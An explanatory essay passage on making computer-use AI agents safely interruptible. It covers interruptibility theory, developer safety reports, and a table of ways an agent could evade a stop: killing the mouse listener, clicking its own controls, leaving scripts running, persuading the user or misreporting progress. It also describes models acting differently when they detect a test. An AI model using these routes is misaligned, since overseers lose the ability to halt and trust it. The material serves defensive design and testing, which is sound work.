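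None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all the requirements, but the requirements still help determine how an agent should respond to an accidental touch. The agent should stop, because the first requirement makes no exception for unintended presses. If a faulty mouse stops it 80 times an hour, the agent can report the fault, but it shouldn't make the override less sensitive on its own. The bookkeeper should make that decision, and may prefer the interruptions to the risk that the agent will miss a real attempt to stop it.

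### How far the theory fits language models

These results describe agents that maximise a clearly defined reward or utility, and they apply less directly to language models. No single formula defines what a language model is trying to achieve, because it learns first from large amounts of text and then from examples, human or automated feedback, and reinforcement learning. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also normally stay fixed while people use it. The bookkeeper's interruptions therefore won't gradually teach her agent to avoid her, unless the developer later trains on records of them.

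The incentive in the invoice example could still arise during training. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly make well-rewarded runs more likely. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it is easy to make all such policy-search methods safely interruptible. In their basic form, these methods use the reward from the run as it happened, including any interruption, so they have the same weakness as Sarsa. A developer who never interrupts the agent in training avoids this particular incentive, but the agent then gets no practice in being stopped.

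A model's instructions could also lead it to work around a stop. If the bookkeeper writes "finish all forty invoices, whatever happens", the model may treat her next mouse movement as an obstacle, like a slow website. Language models also may not have the well-calibrated uncertainty that makes the off-switch game reassuring, as the confident mistakes in Artificial Analysis' office tests suggest.

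Developers' recent safety reports are moderately encouraging about how current models behave, but much of the evidence is only indirectly about whether they accept being stopped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope far more reliably than its predecessor. Staying within scope is different from accepting a stop, though a model that does the first may be more likely to do the second. An agent that poses little risk of catastrophe could also still override its user in smaller ways, such as by reopening a form the user has just closed.

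The same reports also contain reasons for caution. Anthropic raised Claude Fable 5.1's risk rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour.

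### Keeping the override out of the agent's reach

The engineering answer is a hard interrupt that runs outside the model with privileges the agent lacks, so that the agent can't switch it off, change its settings or act without passing through it. The check before every mouse and keyboard event is one part of this. The developer also has to close the indirect routes:

| What an agent could do | What can prevent it |
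|---|---|
| Click "Continue" after a stop | The harness rejects the agent's clicks on its own controls |
| End the program that listens for the mouse | The listener runs under an account the agent can't control |
| Withdraw the listener's permissions | The operating system requires a person to approve the change |
| Leave a script running after the stop | The harness starts every program in a group it can end |
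| Persuade the user not to stop it | No technical barrier |

Codex on the Mac has several of these barriers. According to OpenAI's May 2026 instructions, its computer-use feature can't operate Codex itself or terminal apps, because doing so could bypass Codex's security policies. It therefore can't click through its own approval requests or open a terminal window to shut down a safety program. It also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts, which protects the permissions that a mouse listener needs.

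Barring terminal apps only prevents Codex from using a terminal through the screen. Codex can also run shell commands directly, under separate sandbox and approval settings. If a user loosened those settings enough, a command could end a listener running under the same account.

Claude Code leaves its own terminal window visible to the user but removes it from the screenshots, so the model can't read approval prompts or other terminal text from the screen. Anthropic also allows only one session at a time to control the computer. If the user stops that session, it keeps its lock until it exits, so a second session can't take over the mouse before then.

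Hiding a window limits what an agent can see without reducing its privileges. Claude Code lets the user approve access to terminal apps and System Settings, with a warning for each. Claude can click in an approved terminal but not type, yet Claude Code still warns that terminal access is equivalent to shell access. A bookkeeper who wants a dependable override should refuse both requests unless the task needs them.

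On Windows, a developer can prevent the agent from clicking the override's buttons by running the override at a higher integrity level than the agent, because Windows blocks synthetic input from lower-level programs to higher-level ones. PyAutoGUI's fail-safe has no such protection from a model that writes the script.

If the harness controls every route and works correctly, separation guarantees that the agent takes no new action after a stop, even if the model has misread the screen, followed malicious text on a web page or learned to avoid interruptions. A flaw in the harness or the operating system can break this guarantee, and recent models are increasingly good at finding such flaws. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released at the time.

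Soares and colleagues object to relying on restraints of this kind. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around limits that its designers thought were secure. This is a good argument against treating separation as a substitute for better training, but separation is still useful. Developers can't yet confirm that training has removed every incentive to resist, and a harness that the agent can't alter also protects against ordinary mistakes.

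Separation also doesn't ensure that the bookkeeper will use the override. The model writes the progress reports she reads, and it may be able to choose between a visible window and a hidden one. An agent that had learned to avoid interruptions could report that everything was going well, or suggest that she lower the mouse sensitivity because the pauses were slowing it down. The harness can help by showing her its own record of the agent's actions, and by changing the sensitivity only in response to physical input or an assistive program she has registered.

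Once the user hands back control, whether the agent respects her stop depends partly on the model again. Suppose she stopped the agent from dragging invoice seventeen into Harlow Paper's folder. The harness can block the same drag, but the agent could copy the file there and delete the original, or rename the folder. No list of forbidden actions would cover every way of reaching the same result. Developers can test for this by stopping an agent, returning control with a clear explanation, and counting how often it finds another way to do what the user stopped.
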